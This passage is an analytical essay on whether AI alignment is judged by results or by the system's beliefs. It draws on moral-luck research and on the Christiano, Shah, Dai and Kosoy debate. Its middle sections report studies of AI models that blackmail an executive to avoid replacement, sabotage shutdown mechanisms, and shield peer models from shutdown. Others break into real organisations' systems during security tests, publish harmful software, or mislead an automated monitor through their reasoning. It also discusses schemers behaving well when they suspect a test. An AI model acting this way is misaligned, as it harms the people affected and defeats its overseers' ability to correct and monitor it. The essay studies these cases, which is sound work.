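When people judge how wrong an act was, they come close to applying the belief-relative standard. In Cushman's example, it is wrong to feed a guest a cake you believe is poisoned, even if you have no wish to harm him, but not wrong to feed him a cake you hope is poisoned but don't at all believe is. Judgments of blame and punishment depend much more on results. This is the reverse of Moore's view, in which the facts determine whether the act was wrong and the agent's state of mind determines the blame.

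The results also suggest how people would treat the poisoner. Cushman found that when an agent intended harm but caused none, people's blame fell by more than their judgement of how wrong the act was. In a further experiment, the harm happened anyway, but from another cause. For example, Jenny's partner lets go in time and then burns himself on a different piece of hot metal. People blamed and punished the would-be attacker less than when nobody was hurt at all. Cushman proposes that people judge by two processes. In one, they start from a harm and trace it to whoever caused it. In the other, they start from an act and consider the mind behind it. If someone else caused the harm, the first process leads people to clear the agent.

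Other researchers doubt that outcomes have much direct effect on blame. Cushman's scenarios don't mention whether Jenny took any precautions. Nobes, Panagiotaki and Martin (2023), in *Moral luck and the roles of outcome and negligence in moral judgments*, argue that people who read that she burned her partner's hand assume she was careless and blame her for that. They tested this with the case of Peter Garmess, who came home in 1984, heard noises upstairs, fetched his gun, shot at a shadow in his daughter's room and killed a burglar. In a 1989 study by Alicke and Davis, readers rated his blame at 3.61 out of 10 when the dead man was a burglar and 5.78 when he was an innocent family friend.

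In an experiment with 300 participants, Nobes and colleagues varied the victim and the weapon (a gun or a baseball bat). Neither change made much difference by itself, but participants' judgements of wrongness, blame and punishment depended heavily on how negligent they thought Garmess had been. A second experiment, with 241 people, compared an armed man with an unarmed one, and a harmed intruder with an unharmed one. Perceived negligence again affected all three judgements, but the outcome now also had a strong direct effect on punishment.

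Kneer and Machery, who reach a similar conclusion, asked people to judge two mothers, Anna and Beth, who each leave a two-year-old beside a full bath for five minutes to answer the phone. Anna's son drowns and Beth's is unharmed. When 196 people each read about one mother, they judged Anna more harshly. But in experiments where the same person judged both, the vast majority gave the two mothers the same ratings for blame and wrongness, though the outcome still had more effect on punishment. Kneer and Machery conclude that the puzzle of moral luck doesn't really arise, because on reflection most people don't have the intuition that luck makes a moral difference. When people see only one case, they overestimate how likely the accident was, and so think the unlucky mother more negligent.

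This explains the experiments better than it resolves the philosophical puzzle. The minority could be right about an intuition that most people reject, and the effect persists in judgments about punishment, which is part of what troubled philosophers about Hal and Peter. But the explanation does suggest that an evaluator judging the unlucky doctor's prescription should look at it next to an identical prescription that worked.

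Some of the research that Kupfer and colleagues review suggests that evaluators of AI systems could be especially prone to these errors. People doing a second task at the same time can still tell an accident from a deliberate harm, but they judge the accident more harshly than they otherwise would. Raters who have to get through many transcripts in an hour may be in a similar state. Kupfer and colleagues also report that people blame someone much less for a bad result that was outside their control, but don't reduce praise in the same way for a good one. This difference would favour the gambler and the dreamer.

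In all these experiments, however, people judged other people. Much of the effect seems to depend on how much carelessness they infer from a bad result, and they may infer more or less from a machine's mistake than from a doctor's. The effect sizes therefore shouldn't be assumed to hold for AI systems without a separate test.

### What a result shows about the agent

Judging a decision by its outcome can be reasonable. Baron and Hershey distinguish between *actor information*, which only the person deciding has, *judge information*, which only the evaluator has, and *joint information*, which both have. The outcome is judge information. The evaluator can use it to infer something about the actor information, since a bad result is more likely if the person had reason to expect one. But if the evaluator already knows everything the person knew, the outcome is no longer useful for this. Baron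 and Hershey designed their experiments to meet this condition, which is why they call the effect of outcomes on people's judgments a bias.

Some invented numbers show how much one result can reveal. An evaluator learns that an AI doctor gave a patient a risky drug, but not why. She thinks there is a 0.9 chance that it had a well-founded credence of 0.95, and a 0.1 chance that it was gambling at even odds. If the patient dies, the probability that it was gambling becomes

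(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.05 / 0.095 ≈ 0.53.

If the patient recovers, it becomes 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.855) ≈ 0.06. So a death raises her suspicion from 10 per cent to 53, while a recovery lowers it only to 6. That is good reason to open an inquiry after a death, and Baron and Hershey note that nobody sets up commissions to investigate policies that turned out well. But 53 per cent is far from a finding of guilt. Once investigators have found the trial in the doctor's log and checked that it was sound, the death no longer counts against the decision.

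An outcome can also teach something about the next decision. If someone draws a red card from a deck of unknown composition, she should raise her estimate of the proportion of red cards. If she draws it from an ordinary deck, and then puts it back and shuffles, she has learned nothing. Baron and Hershey built their last experiment on this difference. They asked 111 students to imagine a partner who chooses a deck twice, winning $20 for both of them each time the card is red. One deck is ordinary, and the other is a "mystery deck". In one version the partner tries the mystery deck first, wins, and then switches to the ordinary one. This is poor judgement, because the red card was a reason to stay. In another version the partner loses with the mystery deck and then switches, which is sensible. Both partners get the same result again on the second draw. The students then said how much they would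 pay, or want to be paid, to let the partner decide for them in future:

| Partner | More willing | Less willing | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Won twice, switched for no good reason | 13 | 1 | 15 |
| Lost twice, switched for a good reason | 3 | 12 | 14 |

About half didn't change their minds, and nearly all of those who did preferred the worse decision-maker. This was in a class on thinking and decision-making that Baron taught.

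A long record is much better evidence of whether an AI's credences deserve trust, because luck tends to average out. Suppose an AI doctor gives risky drugs to twenty patients and each time reports a credence of 0.95 that the patient will survive. If its credences are well founded, about one patient will die, and the probability of five or more deaths is roughly one in 400. If it is a dreamer, whose evidence only ever supports even odds, about ten will die. With only one patient each, an unlucky doctor could look worse than a lucky dreamer, but twenty patients will almost certainly distinguish them.

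However, the twenty results must be reasonably independent. If the drug in the sound trial was mislabelled at the factory, every doctor that relied on the trial will give its patients the wrong drug, and twenty deaths will result from one piece of bad luck. This is a particular problem with AI systems because thousands of copies of one model may read the same source and reach the same conclusion on the same day. A very long record may then give an evaluator little more information than a single result.

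Records also help against deception. Baron and Hershey point out that judging by results makes more sense when decision-makers have a motive to mislead their evaluators about what they knew. A poisoner whose drug kills a patient, as it expected, can claim that it was 95 per cent sure of a cure and had terrible luck. After one death, an evaluator may have no way to refute this. After twenty patients, about nineteen will be dead, and the claim will no longer be credible.

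No such record will expose the schemer as long as it keeps giving the safe drug, because its results and its regret, by either measure, will match the cautious doctor's for every patient. More patients of the same kind won't help, because the two doctors differ only in what they would do if good treatment stopped earning trust. The useful tests are cases where the doctor has reason to think nobody will ever learn what it prescribed, but a hostile system that suspects a test has every reason to prescribe the safe drug there too.

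## Reported AI actions that rested on a false or doubtful belief

An AI that suspects it is being tested has a reason to behave well, whatever it would do elsewhere. Researchers tried to measure this effect for Anthropic's June 2025 report *Agentic misalignment*. They put Claude Opus 4, one of Anthropic's models, in charge of a fictional firm's email. It learned from the messages that an executive was about to shut it down and replace it, and that he was having an affair. The researchers had closed off the gentler ways of stopping him, so blackmail looked like the only one left. They then added an instruction to work out whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment before doing anything.

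In 500 runs, the model's written reasoning came down on one side or the other 431 times. Anthropic gives percentages, and the counts follow from them:

| What the model wrote | Runs | Runs in which it blackmailed him |
|---|---|---|
| This is a real deployment | 107 (21.4%) | 59 (55.1%) |
| This is an evaluation | 324 (64.8%) | 21 (6.5%) |

None of these runs harmed anyone, because the executive didn't exist, so someone who judged only by results would have nothing to report. The verdict on the 59 runs in the first row is different under the belief-relative standard. If the model believed what it wrote, it threatened a man it thought was real, and its mistake about him is no defence. The model then resembles the AI doctor that tries to poison its patient and cures him by accident.

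The 21 runs in the second row are harder to judge, since a model that thinks it is writing to an invented character does not believe it is threatening anyone. It is odd that there are so few. A person who believed that a scene was make-believe would have less reason to hold back, but the model held back more. It probably took "evaluation" to mean that somebody was grading it. A scheming model would reason this way, but so would a model that had merely learned what a good answer to a test looks like.

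Anthropic warns that a model's written reasoning may not reflect the process that produced its action. The researchers also didn't assign the beliefs at random, so whatever made the model write "real" in some runs may also have made it more inclined to blackmail. Without the notice, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 86 per cent of runs when it faced only replacement, and in 96 per cent when it also had a goal that conflicted with the firm's. Anthropic suggests that models ordinarily assume their situation is real. That may be so, but 55 per cent is well below either figure, which suggests that considering the question restrained the model even when it answered "real". In later audit work, Anthropic chose its main case studies from transcripts in which the model never mentions being in an evaluation, but it still doesn't claim to have ruled out subtler forms of awareness.

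### Mistaking what the user wants

Another set of experiments concerns what a model believes its user wants. In 2025 Palisade Research gave models maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. According to *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, o3, then OpenAI's most capable model, sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of the first 100 runs. When told to allow the shutdown, three OpenAI models still sabotaged the mechanism at least once, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time. Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Some of them, this time including Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted the mechanism, and how often they did so depended on how strong and clear the instruction to allow shutdown was.

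Google DeepMind's interpretability team looked into the reasons in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*. They rebuilt the experiment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro through it 1,000 times with each of several messages from the user:

| What the user's message said about shutdown | Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| A shutdown warning may come, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes precedence over every other instruction | 100% |
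| The same, and a newer model will then replace this one | 100% |

The strict measure counts trying to hand in the answers early, or looking at a file first, as a failure, so Gemini's 7 per cent pass rate doesn't mean that it sabotaged anything in the other 93 per cent of runs. The two clearest messages also ended resistance in o3 and o4-mini, over 500 runs. When the shutdown order came only after the maths was finished, all three models obeyed it every time.

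In a third of the runs where Gemini didn't comply with the first version, its reasoning included doubt about whether the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge. Failures were much rarer after an advance warning, but 89 per cent of them included this doubt. If Gemini sincerely thought that its user wanted it to find a way round the shutdown, it was aligned by Christiano's definition. Similarly, the DeepMind team class such behaviour as a risk of accidents, where nobody intends the harm, rather than as a model pursuing its own agenda.

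One reader replied that the original instructions weren't very ambiguous. If a teacher says someone may come to take your pen during a quiz and that you should let them, you don't hide it. A member of the team answered that the scene was more like an escape room where a voice warns you that taking the key will end the game. You would assume the voice was part of the puzzle.

The escape room explains how Gemini could have come to its belief, but wondering whether something is a puzzle is far from being sure that it is. Suppose that losing the answers to some easy maths problems does the user 1 unit of harm, and that disabling a switch he meant to use does him 20. Resisting is then better for him only if Gemini's credence that he wants resistance is above 20/21, or about 95 per cent. Below that, a model that is trying to help should let itself be shut down, even if it thinks it is probably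 failing the puzzle. So the instructions may have been ambiguous enough to excuse Gemini's doubt, but not its attempts to disable or rename the script.

One reader argued that any system with a task will see that being shut down gets in the way, and that today's models obey clear instructions only because they care more about doing so. A member of the DeepMind team accepted that this pattern could become dangerous, but said the experiment gives no extra evidence of a general wish to survive. He seems right about the experiment. But Palisade found that its own clarified wording didn't completely remove the resistance, and the DeepMind team confirmed this, so the models may still have a mild preference for surviving.

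Unclear priorities may not explain every case. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports experiments by researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz in which models protected other models from being shut down. In 99.7 per cent of trials, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for a model it had worked well with. Another Google DeepMind team had found that scheming to avoid shutdown almost disappeared once prompts stopped stressing the importance of the goal, but Dawn Song's group told Fortune that their prompts contained no such language. That removes one source of confusion, though a model could still have misread what its user wanted.

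### Real organisations taken for part of an exercise

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. Each test required a model to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a fictional company. The model was told it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had given it access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributed the breaches mainly to the models' false belief that everything they could reach was part of the exercise. It described the breaches as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

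In September Anthropic withdrew much of this. By then it had found a fourth incident and had studied the first three by replaying parts of the transcripts, changing what the model saw, and checking whether it acted differently. The company now thinks it should not have made strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said they were. It instead blames Claude for reading the evidence in whatever way justified continuing and for pursuing the task recklessly. METR has agreed to investigate independently, but the findings below come from Anthropic's study of its own models.

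The four models didn't share one belief, and one of them knew that its target was real.

**Claude Opus 4.7** found a company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, and wrote in its reasoning that this was a real website with real users. It continued because it assumed the company was part of the exercise. When researchers paused the transcript and asked, it said that the company was real 89 per cent of the time and that it had authorisation 75 per cent of the time. Asked who had given the authorisation, it conceded every time that it had none for a live system. Its mistake was about permission. Extra evidence that the company was real barely changed how often the model acted against it in replays, from 69 per cent to 67 per cent. A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut the rate to 23 per cent, and in most of those replays the model only read data. A note from the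 operator forbidding it cut the rate to zero.

**An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** also believed that its targets were part of the exercise, and never described them as simulated. After accidentally making its task impossible, it tried to give up, but the command didn't work. It tried seven more times. Anthropic is less worried about this case than the others, partly because the model tried to give up.

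An internal research model asked whether the internet it had reached was real. After running tests for a long while, it concluded that it was inside a complete replica. Much later it recognised the name of a real company and stopped. In July Anthropic took this as the behaviour it most wanted to see. But when the researchers replayed the transcript from that moment, the model backed off within ten steps in only 5.5 per cent of runs, so the good ending was mostly luck. It stopped in every replay where the researchers wrote into its reasoning that the company was real, so it would act on that belief if it had it, but it was slow to form it. A separate copy of the model, shown the test results one at a time, thought that 66 per cent pointed to the real internet. The original model had read only 31 per cent that way during the incident.

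Claude Mythos 5's action is the hardest to excuse. It published harmful software on a public registry, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its reasoning, it repeatedly called its environment a simulation. Early on, it wrote that publishing to the real registry would be a real and unacceptable attack, but it then talked itself out of the concern. Separate copies of the model, shown the results of its actions one by one, judged 79 per cent of them likely to come from real systems. In the original transcript, it said this of 1 per cent.

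That comparison exaggerates the bias a little, because the separate copies hadn't seen the instructions, and an operator's statement that there is no internet access is often good evidence. But enough contrary evidence can outweigh it. Suppose the statement justified odds of 99 to 1 that the internet was simulated, and each new observation was twice as likely if the internet was real. After seven independent observations, the odds would favour the real internet by 128 to 99. The observations weren't independent, since one very thorough simulation would explain many of them at once. Still, there were far more than seven, and by the evidence-relative standard Mythos 5 should at least have stopped to check. Anthropic found that it never systematically tested whether the internet was real.

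The replays also cast doubt on whether the belief explains what Mythos 5 did. Just before it committed itself, the researchers inserted clues that its surroundings were real. The share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, yet it went ahead about 45 per cent of the time either way. By the kind of test that Ward and colleagues use for intention, the belief that it was in a simulation didn't move Mythos 5 to act in many of these runs. A plain statement that the machine it had contacted was on the public internet always deterred it from the original plan, but in 22 per cent of those runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

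Anthropic found no sign that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. Tools that try to translate a model's internal activity into words picked up hints of unspoken doubt at 19 per cent of the steps where it called its surroundings simulated, but these tools can produce false readings, and Anthropic calls the evidence weak. The model also admitted possible harm in 27 per cent of cases when the researchers said that no operator would read its answer, compared with 13 per cent otherwise. Perhaps it had no settled belief, and what it wrote at each step partly depended on what it was already doing. When asked about real-world effects shortly after committing itself to the plan, it acknowledged them in up to 88 per cent of answers, but after 250 actions the figure was about 15 per cent.

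A practical problem with judging an AI by its stated beliefs is that they can sway the judge. Anthropic had another Claude model, an automated monitor for dangerous behaviour, review the transcript of Mythos 5's actions. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions when it could read Mythos 5's reasoning, because it concluded from the reasoning that nothing was real. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half.

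### A false reading in an aircraft

A simpler case involves a system with no reasoning that could be biased. *A real life example of an aligned system killing hundreds*, a July 2026 LessWrong post, describes two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX. The plane handled differently from earlier 737s when its nose was high, so Boeing added a system, MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a sensor reported too steep an angle. In the post's admittedly simplified account, the sensor failed on two flights and reported a steep climb that wasn't happening. MCAS pushed the nose down, the pilots hadn't learned how to stop it, and more than 300 people died. The post argues that MCAS was aligned in Christiano's sense, because it was trying to do what its designers wanted and was merely "seeing" the world wrong.

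An AI can be intent-aligned and still make fatal mistakes, but MCAS is a doubtful example. It is hard to see what it would mean for MCAS to try to do something, beyond doing what its designers built it to do, and one commenter objected that on this reading a car that kills people is also aligned. MCAS had no credence that its sensor might be faulty, so there is almost nothing for the belief-relative standard to assess.

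The MCAS case is more useful for showing how much the judgment depends on what counts as part of the system. If the sensor is included, the system acted on no good evidence and failed, as the post accepts. If only the software counts, its evidence was the false reading and it responded as intended. An evaluator who defines the system narrowly enough can describe almost any failure as sound behaviour on bad information. The post is too generous in saying that the crashes weren't exactly the designers' fault. Even if the software was right by its evidence, the designers chose what evidence it would act on and how sure it had to be, and the post itself says that pilots weren't properly trained to stop it.

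Claude had something MCAS lacked, the ability to doubt what it was told, and Anthropic's findings are mostly about how badly it used it.

### How much "this is probably a test" can excuse

Suppose a model has a credence *q* that its situation is real, and that its next action would do harm *h* if so. The expected harm is *q* × *h*. If the situation is a test, finishing the task is worth some benefit *b*, so going ahead has an expected value of

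(1 − *q*) × *b* − *q* × *h*,

which is above zero only if *h* is less than (1 − *q*)/*q* times *b*. (This assumes that finishing is worth nothing if the situation is real, and that the model can stop at no cost.)

| Credence that it is real | Go ahead only if the harm is less than |
|---|---|
| 25% | 3 times the benefit |
| 5% | 19 times |
| 2% | 49 times |
| 1% | 99 times |
| 0.1% | 999 times |

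The first three rows come from the transcripts. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.7 what it was attacking, it gave an average probability of 25 per cent that the target was a real company with no connection to the exercise. Mythos 5 gave 5 per cent when asked the same kind of question. When the researchers pointed out that it was proceeding anyway, it called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 2 per cent or less.

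If a model had stopped, the evaluators would have lost one result in one test. Breaking into a stranger's live systems must be more than 19 times as bad as that, and I think more than 49 times. So if the models' answers were their real credences, both acted wrongly by their own beliefs, and we can conclude this without the evidence-relative standard. This is clear for Opus 4.7. Mythos 5 could avoid this conclusion only if its credence that the systems were real was well below any it reported, and it had no grounds for a credence that low.

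A model can still reasonably start such an exercise. Of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic first reviewed, six breached a real organisation, or about one in 23,500. That is only a rough guide to how often a supposedly sealed test is open, but it means a model that trusts the assurance at the outset will nearly always be right. If the harm would be 1,000 times the benefit, a credence of one in 23,500 that the test is open permits going ahead. The models went wrong by keeping their credence that low, or acting as though they had, while signs of the real internet accumulated.

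The same small credence can also apply to many decisions. If a thousand copies of a model each act on an estimated 1 per cent chance of causing real harm, and the estimate is correct, about ten of them will cause it.

Anthropic built a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 exercise to compare its models. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of 150 runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31 per cent and the newer Mythos 5.1 in 33 per cent. In every harmful run the model had said, correctly, that it believed something about the situation was fake. Nobody came to harm, and nobody would have if the models' beliefs were true, so the formula sets the harm at zero. Anthropic still finds the results concerning, because a model that takes "simulated" as permission could do real harm if it is wrong even once, and it may not be able to tell. This seems right as a worry about the models' habits but weaker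 as a criticism of any single run, especially as Anthropic admits that its copies may be recognisably artificial.

Models behaved better in the blackmail experiment when they thought the situation was a test, but worse in the hacking exercises. The difference may come from what each model thought the test was for. An email assistant that suspects a test may expect the grader to disapprove of blackmail, while a model in a hacking exercise has been told to attack something. Whatever the reason, evaluators can't assume that a model's suspicion of a test biases the results in a particular direction.

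When an AI doubts whether a target is real, the best act is usually to stop or ask, rather than attack or reason harder about the question. The models had little help in doing so, since they worked for hours with no human turns and the early Opus 4.6's means of abandoning the task was broken. Anthropic replayed the internal model's transcript with a working command for abandoning an impossible task and a promise of no penalty for using it. From the point where the model lost its original target, it gave up within four steps every time. From a later point, when it was already debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten steps in only 40 per cent of runs.

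Training can make a model more or less likely to stop working on a task, just as it can make it more or less likely to guess instead of saying "I don't know". Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with exercises that set impossible tasks and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It trained another version without these exercises and also penalized it for asking unnecessary questions. Anthropic released the second version because staff found it much more usable and there was weak evidence that the exercises made models lazy. It now considers leaving them out a mistake. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best, the released model averages about 4.1, and a version trained with a wider range of such exercises averages about 2.8.

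## Objections to judging alignment by the agent's own credences

An AI with bad judgment can harm its principal as much as one that wishes her ill, yet still count as aligned by Christiano's definition. Many of the objections to this appeared in the long discussion under his post, which was mostly between Christiano, Rohin Shah, Wei Dai and Vanessa Kosoy. Shah defended the definition, and Dai and Kosoy criticised it.

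### Motivation and competence

Shah treated the definition as a way of dividing up the work. He contrasted two approaches. One is to get an AI's motivation right and then make it competent, and the other is to define the desired behaviour and then optimise for it. Kenton and colleagues later drew the same contrast.

Shah prefers to start with motivation because people already manage that part. It is easy to imagine someone sincerely trying to help, but nobody knows how to derive the best possible behaviour for another person's goals. Starting with motivation also suits an AI that asks questions as it goes along, and Shah expects it to make errors less harmful. An AI that optimises hard for a slightly wrong definition may do terrible things, while a well-meaning but somewhat incompetent AI will probably make small mistakes. He admitted that the idea was informal and that little work had been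 done on it.

The belief-relative standard depends heavily on that last reason. If a well-meaning AI's mistakes are usually small, a definition that excuses them does little damage. But the size of a mistake depends on the AI's task, and an error in a prescription can do much more harm than one in a shopping list.

Dai found the division useful but disliked that it classes some problems as failures of competence. A well-meaning AI might give people power faster than their moral judgement could adapt to it, or offer them pleasures they couldn't resist. It might answer a sincere request for moral advice with a wrong but extremely persuasive argument. Dai thinks such problems are urgent, as is protecting people from manipulation by other AIs, but a reader who sees them all classed as failures of competence may conclude that they can wait.

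Christiano partly conceded this. He agreed that a definition is a bad way to set research priorities, and said he shouldn't have written that the problems he left out were much less urgent. He later decided that the wording did reflect what he meant, and it is still in the post. He argued that a broad definition mixes important problems with less important ones, whereas his picks out one important problem and doesn't claim to cover them all.

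Christiano and Dai disagreed more about the size of the risks than about what to do. Christiano put the chance that AI would become clearly superhuman fairly soon at more than one in three, and guessed that misaligned AI would then destroy about 20 per cent of the future's value. He thought that work on how people's values change might be ten times less cost-effective than work on AI motivation. Dai thought that misaligned AI and the corruption of human values were comparable risks, each above 20 per cent if superhuman AI came that soon. But he pointed out that about twenty people were working full-time on motivation and, as far as he knew, nobody on the corruption of values. Even a risk ten times smaller would justify two people working on it. Christiano said that a ratio of ten to one felt about right.

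So the dispute was largely about what the word "alignment" would lead people to neglect, and Christiano's later term, "intent alignment", makes such neglect less likely. An evidence-relative definition would have the same fault, because an AI could weigh all its evidence properly and still damage people's judgement if nothing in the evidence showed that it would.

Changes in people's values are also a problem for the fact-relative standard. Suppose an AI mistakenly believes that its principal would be happier with apples, and talks her into preferring them. The next time it buys her apples, it is giving her what she wants. Whether it has served her well depends on whether her old or new preferences count, and knowing all the facts doesn't settle that.

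### Wanting good outcomes

People buy an AI for what it will do, so its good intentions may seem irrelevant. Dai compared Christiano's definition with an earlier one from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, under which an aligned system "reliably pursues beneficial goals". If a principal misunderstands her own values and wants something harmful, an AI that tries to do what she wants is aligned by Christiano's definition but not by the Institute's.

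Christiano replied that doing what the principal wants is itself a beneficial goal. An AI with that goal may adopt harmful subgoals because it is wrong about her wishes or about the world. But he argued that it would be unreasonable to require it to have no harmful subgoals, since that "basically requires perfect empirical knowledge" and would be about as hard as never doing any harm.

This is a good answer to an outright ban, but Dai replied that "reliable" and "beneficial" are both matters of degree. An AI that worked out and satisfied its principal's true values would be much more aligned, in the Institute's sense, than one whose goal was to do what she wanted. Christiano answered that "successfully do X" seems to be the same goal as X, and that by "what H wants" he meant some idealised version of her wishes, which is hard to define. That removed much of the disagreement, though Dai advised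 him to state this meaning each time, because in ordinary speech "want" means what someone currently thinks she wants. Dai still thought the word "reliably" made a difference. He thought most people would say that an AI that correctly understood that its principal liked oranges pursued beneficial goals more reliably than one that brought her apples.

Christiano is right that adding "successfully" doesn't change what an AI is trying to do, but someone choosing between two AIs still needs to know how often each succeeds. Suppose one AI doctor is certain to mean well but makes a fatal mistake with one patient in 100. Another has one chance in 1,000 of being hostile and killing everyone it treats, and otherwise makes a fatal mistake with one patient in 1,000. Over 1,000 patients, the expected number of deaths is ten with the first doctor and about two with the second. A hospital that asked only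 which doctor was more likely to be aligned would choose the first. The comparison can easily reverse if a hostile AI could harm far more people than its own patients. Christiano has this danger in mind when he describes the problem as building an AI that, above all, isn't trying to take people's resources or disempower them.

He also asked whether a definition based on good outcomes would count making an AI better at predicting the world as alignment work. If so, he said, the definition doesn't separate alignment from general ability. Dai would count improving the kinds of prediction where errors could be disastrous. More generally, he would include problems that AI makes much worse and problems that AI designers are well placed to solve. That is a reasonable list of things to work on, but an evaluator can't use it to describe the unlucky doctor, whose patient died despite a good prescription.

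### When any harm could be an innocent mistake

Kosoy's objection is more basic. Imagine an AI that assigns probabilities to many hypotheses, some of them about "true reward", a quantity defined to measure whatever the user truly wants. The AI maximises its expected true reward, so it seems to be trying to do what the user wants. But its actions depend on its *prior*, the probabilities it started with. If the prior makes it nearly certain that its user, John, wants to swallow every pill in the pharmacy, it will give him every pill, and his death will count as an innocent mistake. Kosoy concludes that unless the prior includes some specific assumptions about the true reward, such an agent "can be anything at all".

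The belief-relative standard weights each set of preferences *u* that the principal might have by the AI's credence *q*(*u*), and nothing restricts *q*. Any act that would be best for a person with sufficiently strange tastes is therefore the right act if the AI is confident enough that its principal has those tastes.

Kosoy's other example is meant to show that even a highly capable AI could make a disastrous mistake with good intentions. Alpha, a superhuman and well-meaning AI, comes to believe that it is living in a simulation run by a hostile agent called Beta. In the simulated world, the user would approve of a certain irreversible act, so Alpha carries it out. But Alpha is really in our world, where the act is a disaster. This is an argument against Shah's expectation that well-meaning systems will mostly make small errors, because the mistakes of an AI like Alpha could be sophisticated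 plans.

Shah accepted that this could happen but thought it would be surprising, especially if developers trained AIs to be *corrigible*, which roughly means staying open to correction and not acting drastically against people's wishes. If Alpha could predict that the user would say no, it wouldn't be corrigible and would be hard to call intent aligned. Kosoy answered that Alpha might predict a yes, because the user would say yes in the world Alpha believes in. She also took the appeal to corrigibility as an admission that intent alignment alone isn't enough.

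Her alternative is to prove a *subjective regret bound*. Subjective regret is an agent's regret against the facts, averaged over all the possible worlds *w* and weighted by a prior *P*:

Σ *P*(*w*) × (best value available in *w* − value the agent achieves in *w*).

A bound is a proof that this average stays below some small number.

Jill's case shows what such a proof would require. If the prior gives each risky drug an even chance of being the cure, then by Feldman's values even the safe drug has a subjective regret of 25. If the AI first asks a reliable pharmacist, which lowers the value of the outcome by 2, its regret is 2. A designer who wants to guarantee a regret below 5 therefore has to give the AI a way to ask and assume that the pharmacist knows the answer and tells the truth. Christiano's definition doesn't require a way to ask or a reliable pharmacist.

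Trial and error won't produce such a guarantee, because the AI can't try again once the patient is dead. Researchers call irreversible mistakes like this "traps". Shah noted that proofs like Kosoy's have to assume something about traps, for example that the user or the agent already knows where they are. Kosoy hopes to use a prior on which a few actions are safe in the short term, such as doing nothing or asking the user a question. The AI would choose its questions partly at random from a suitable range, which would make it harder to find one that manipulates the user. This prior would exclude any hypothesis on which Alpha had to act without consulting the user, so Beta couldn't exploit one.

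Shah replied that here too the outcome depends entirely on the prior. If the designer's prior gives a probability of 0.999 that the blue drug is the cure, prescribing it has a subjective regret of 0.001 × 200 = 0.2, well within the bound, but John dies if the red drug is the cure. Shah also argued that if a good prior can keep Kosoy's agent from making such mistakes, it can do the same for an intent-aligned one. Kosoy agreed with this last point but thought it supported her, since it means that good intentions must be supplemented by something the definition of intent alignment leaves out.

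She described her method as three steps: design a way for the AI to learn, state assumptions about the real world, and prove that under those assumptions the regret is small. The proof doesn't show that the assumptions are realistic. For that, she would rely on common sense and on other sciences, such as physics, cognitive science and evolutionary biology.

Kosoy is right that a standard that puts no limits on an agent's credences can't rule out any act, and Shah is right that Kosoy's proof moves the difficulty into its assumptions. But the proof requires designers to write those assumptions down, where other people can challenge them. Because the assumptions have to fit what is known about the world, Kosoy's test resembles the evidence-relative standard, except that it uses the designers' evidence instead of the AI's.

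Her objection still partly applies to the evidence-relative standard. How strongly evidence supports a hypothesis depends on how probable the hypothesis was to begin with. If Beta's simulation would look exactly like the real world until the fatal moment, Alpha couldn't tell them apart by observation before then. In that case, whether Alpha acted wrongly by its evidence depends on how probable a reasonable agent would have considered the simulation beforehand.

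Shah and Kosoy also disagreed about how much assurance a proof provides. Shah imagined an engineer who proved a bridge safe against wind and traffic but had never thought of resonance, which then made the bridge collapse. Kosoy answered that resonance follows from the ordinary equations of motion, so a proof that covers every force of realistic size and frequency also covers resonance, even if the engineer never thought of it.

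*My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* raises a different doubt, about establishing safety indirectly. The indirect argument is that an AI that seized control of its own off-switch would presumably score badly on its objective, so a proof that it will score well implies that it won't seize the switch.

Shah argued for working on intent alignment first partly on practical grounds, which he illustrated with an example. Someone has to say whether 21 coin tosses produced more heads than tails, and can build one of two machines to help. The first is easy to build but has a 1 per cent chance of misreporting each toss. The second never makes a mistake but has only an even chance of being finished in time. Building the first gives the right answer about 97 per cent of the time, while trying to build the second gives it 75 per cent of the time, assuming a blind guess when the machine isn't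 ready.

He didn't mean this as an exact model of the choice between research programmes, but it shows what he and Kosoy disagree about, because the machine's errors are random, unlike an error planted by Beta. If a saboteur could choose one toss to misreport each time, the first machine would be wrong whenever the true count was 11 to 10, which happens about a third of the time. The second machine would then be the better choice.

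### Wrong about her wishes, or pursuing something else

Alpha and Beta are far-fetched, so Kosoy also gave a more ordinary case, inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what someone wants from what she does. The inference depends on an assumption about how people's wishes lead to their actions. If the assumption is bad enough, the system may infer something entirely wrong. It is then unclear whether the system is still trying to do what she wants, and Kosoy asked where the line falls between being wrong about what the user wants and optimising for something unrelated.

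Suppose a system assumes that people choose their favourite fruit 80 per cent of the time. Its principal prefers oranges, but she buys apples on four trips out of five because she is usually in a hurry and the shop keeps them by the door. Each purchase of apples multiplies the odds that apples are her favourite by 4, and each purchase of oranges divides them by 4. If the odds start even, they are 64 to 1 in favour of apples after five trips and 4¹², or nearly 17 million to 1, after twenty. She then says that she prefers oranges. Even if the system thinks she is 100 times more likely to say this when it is true than when it is false, the odds are still about 168,000 to 1 in favour of apples, and the system keeps buying them.

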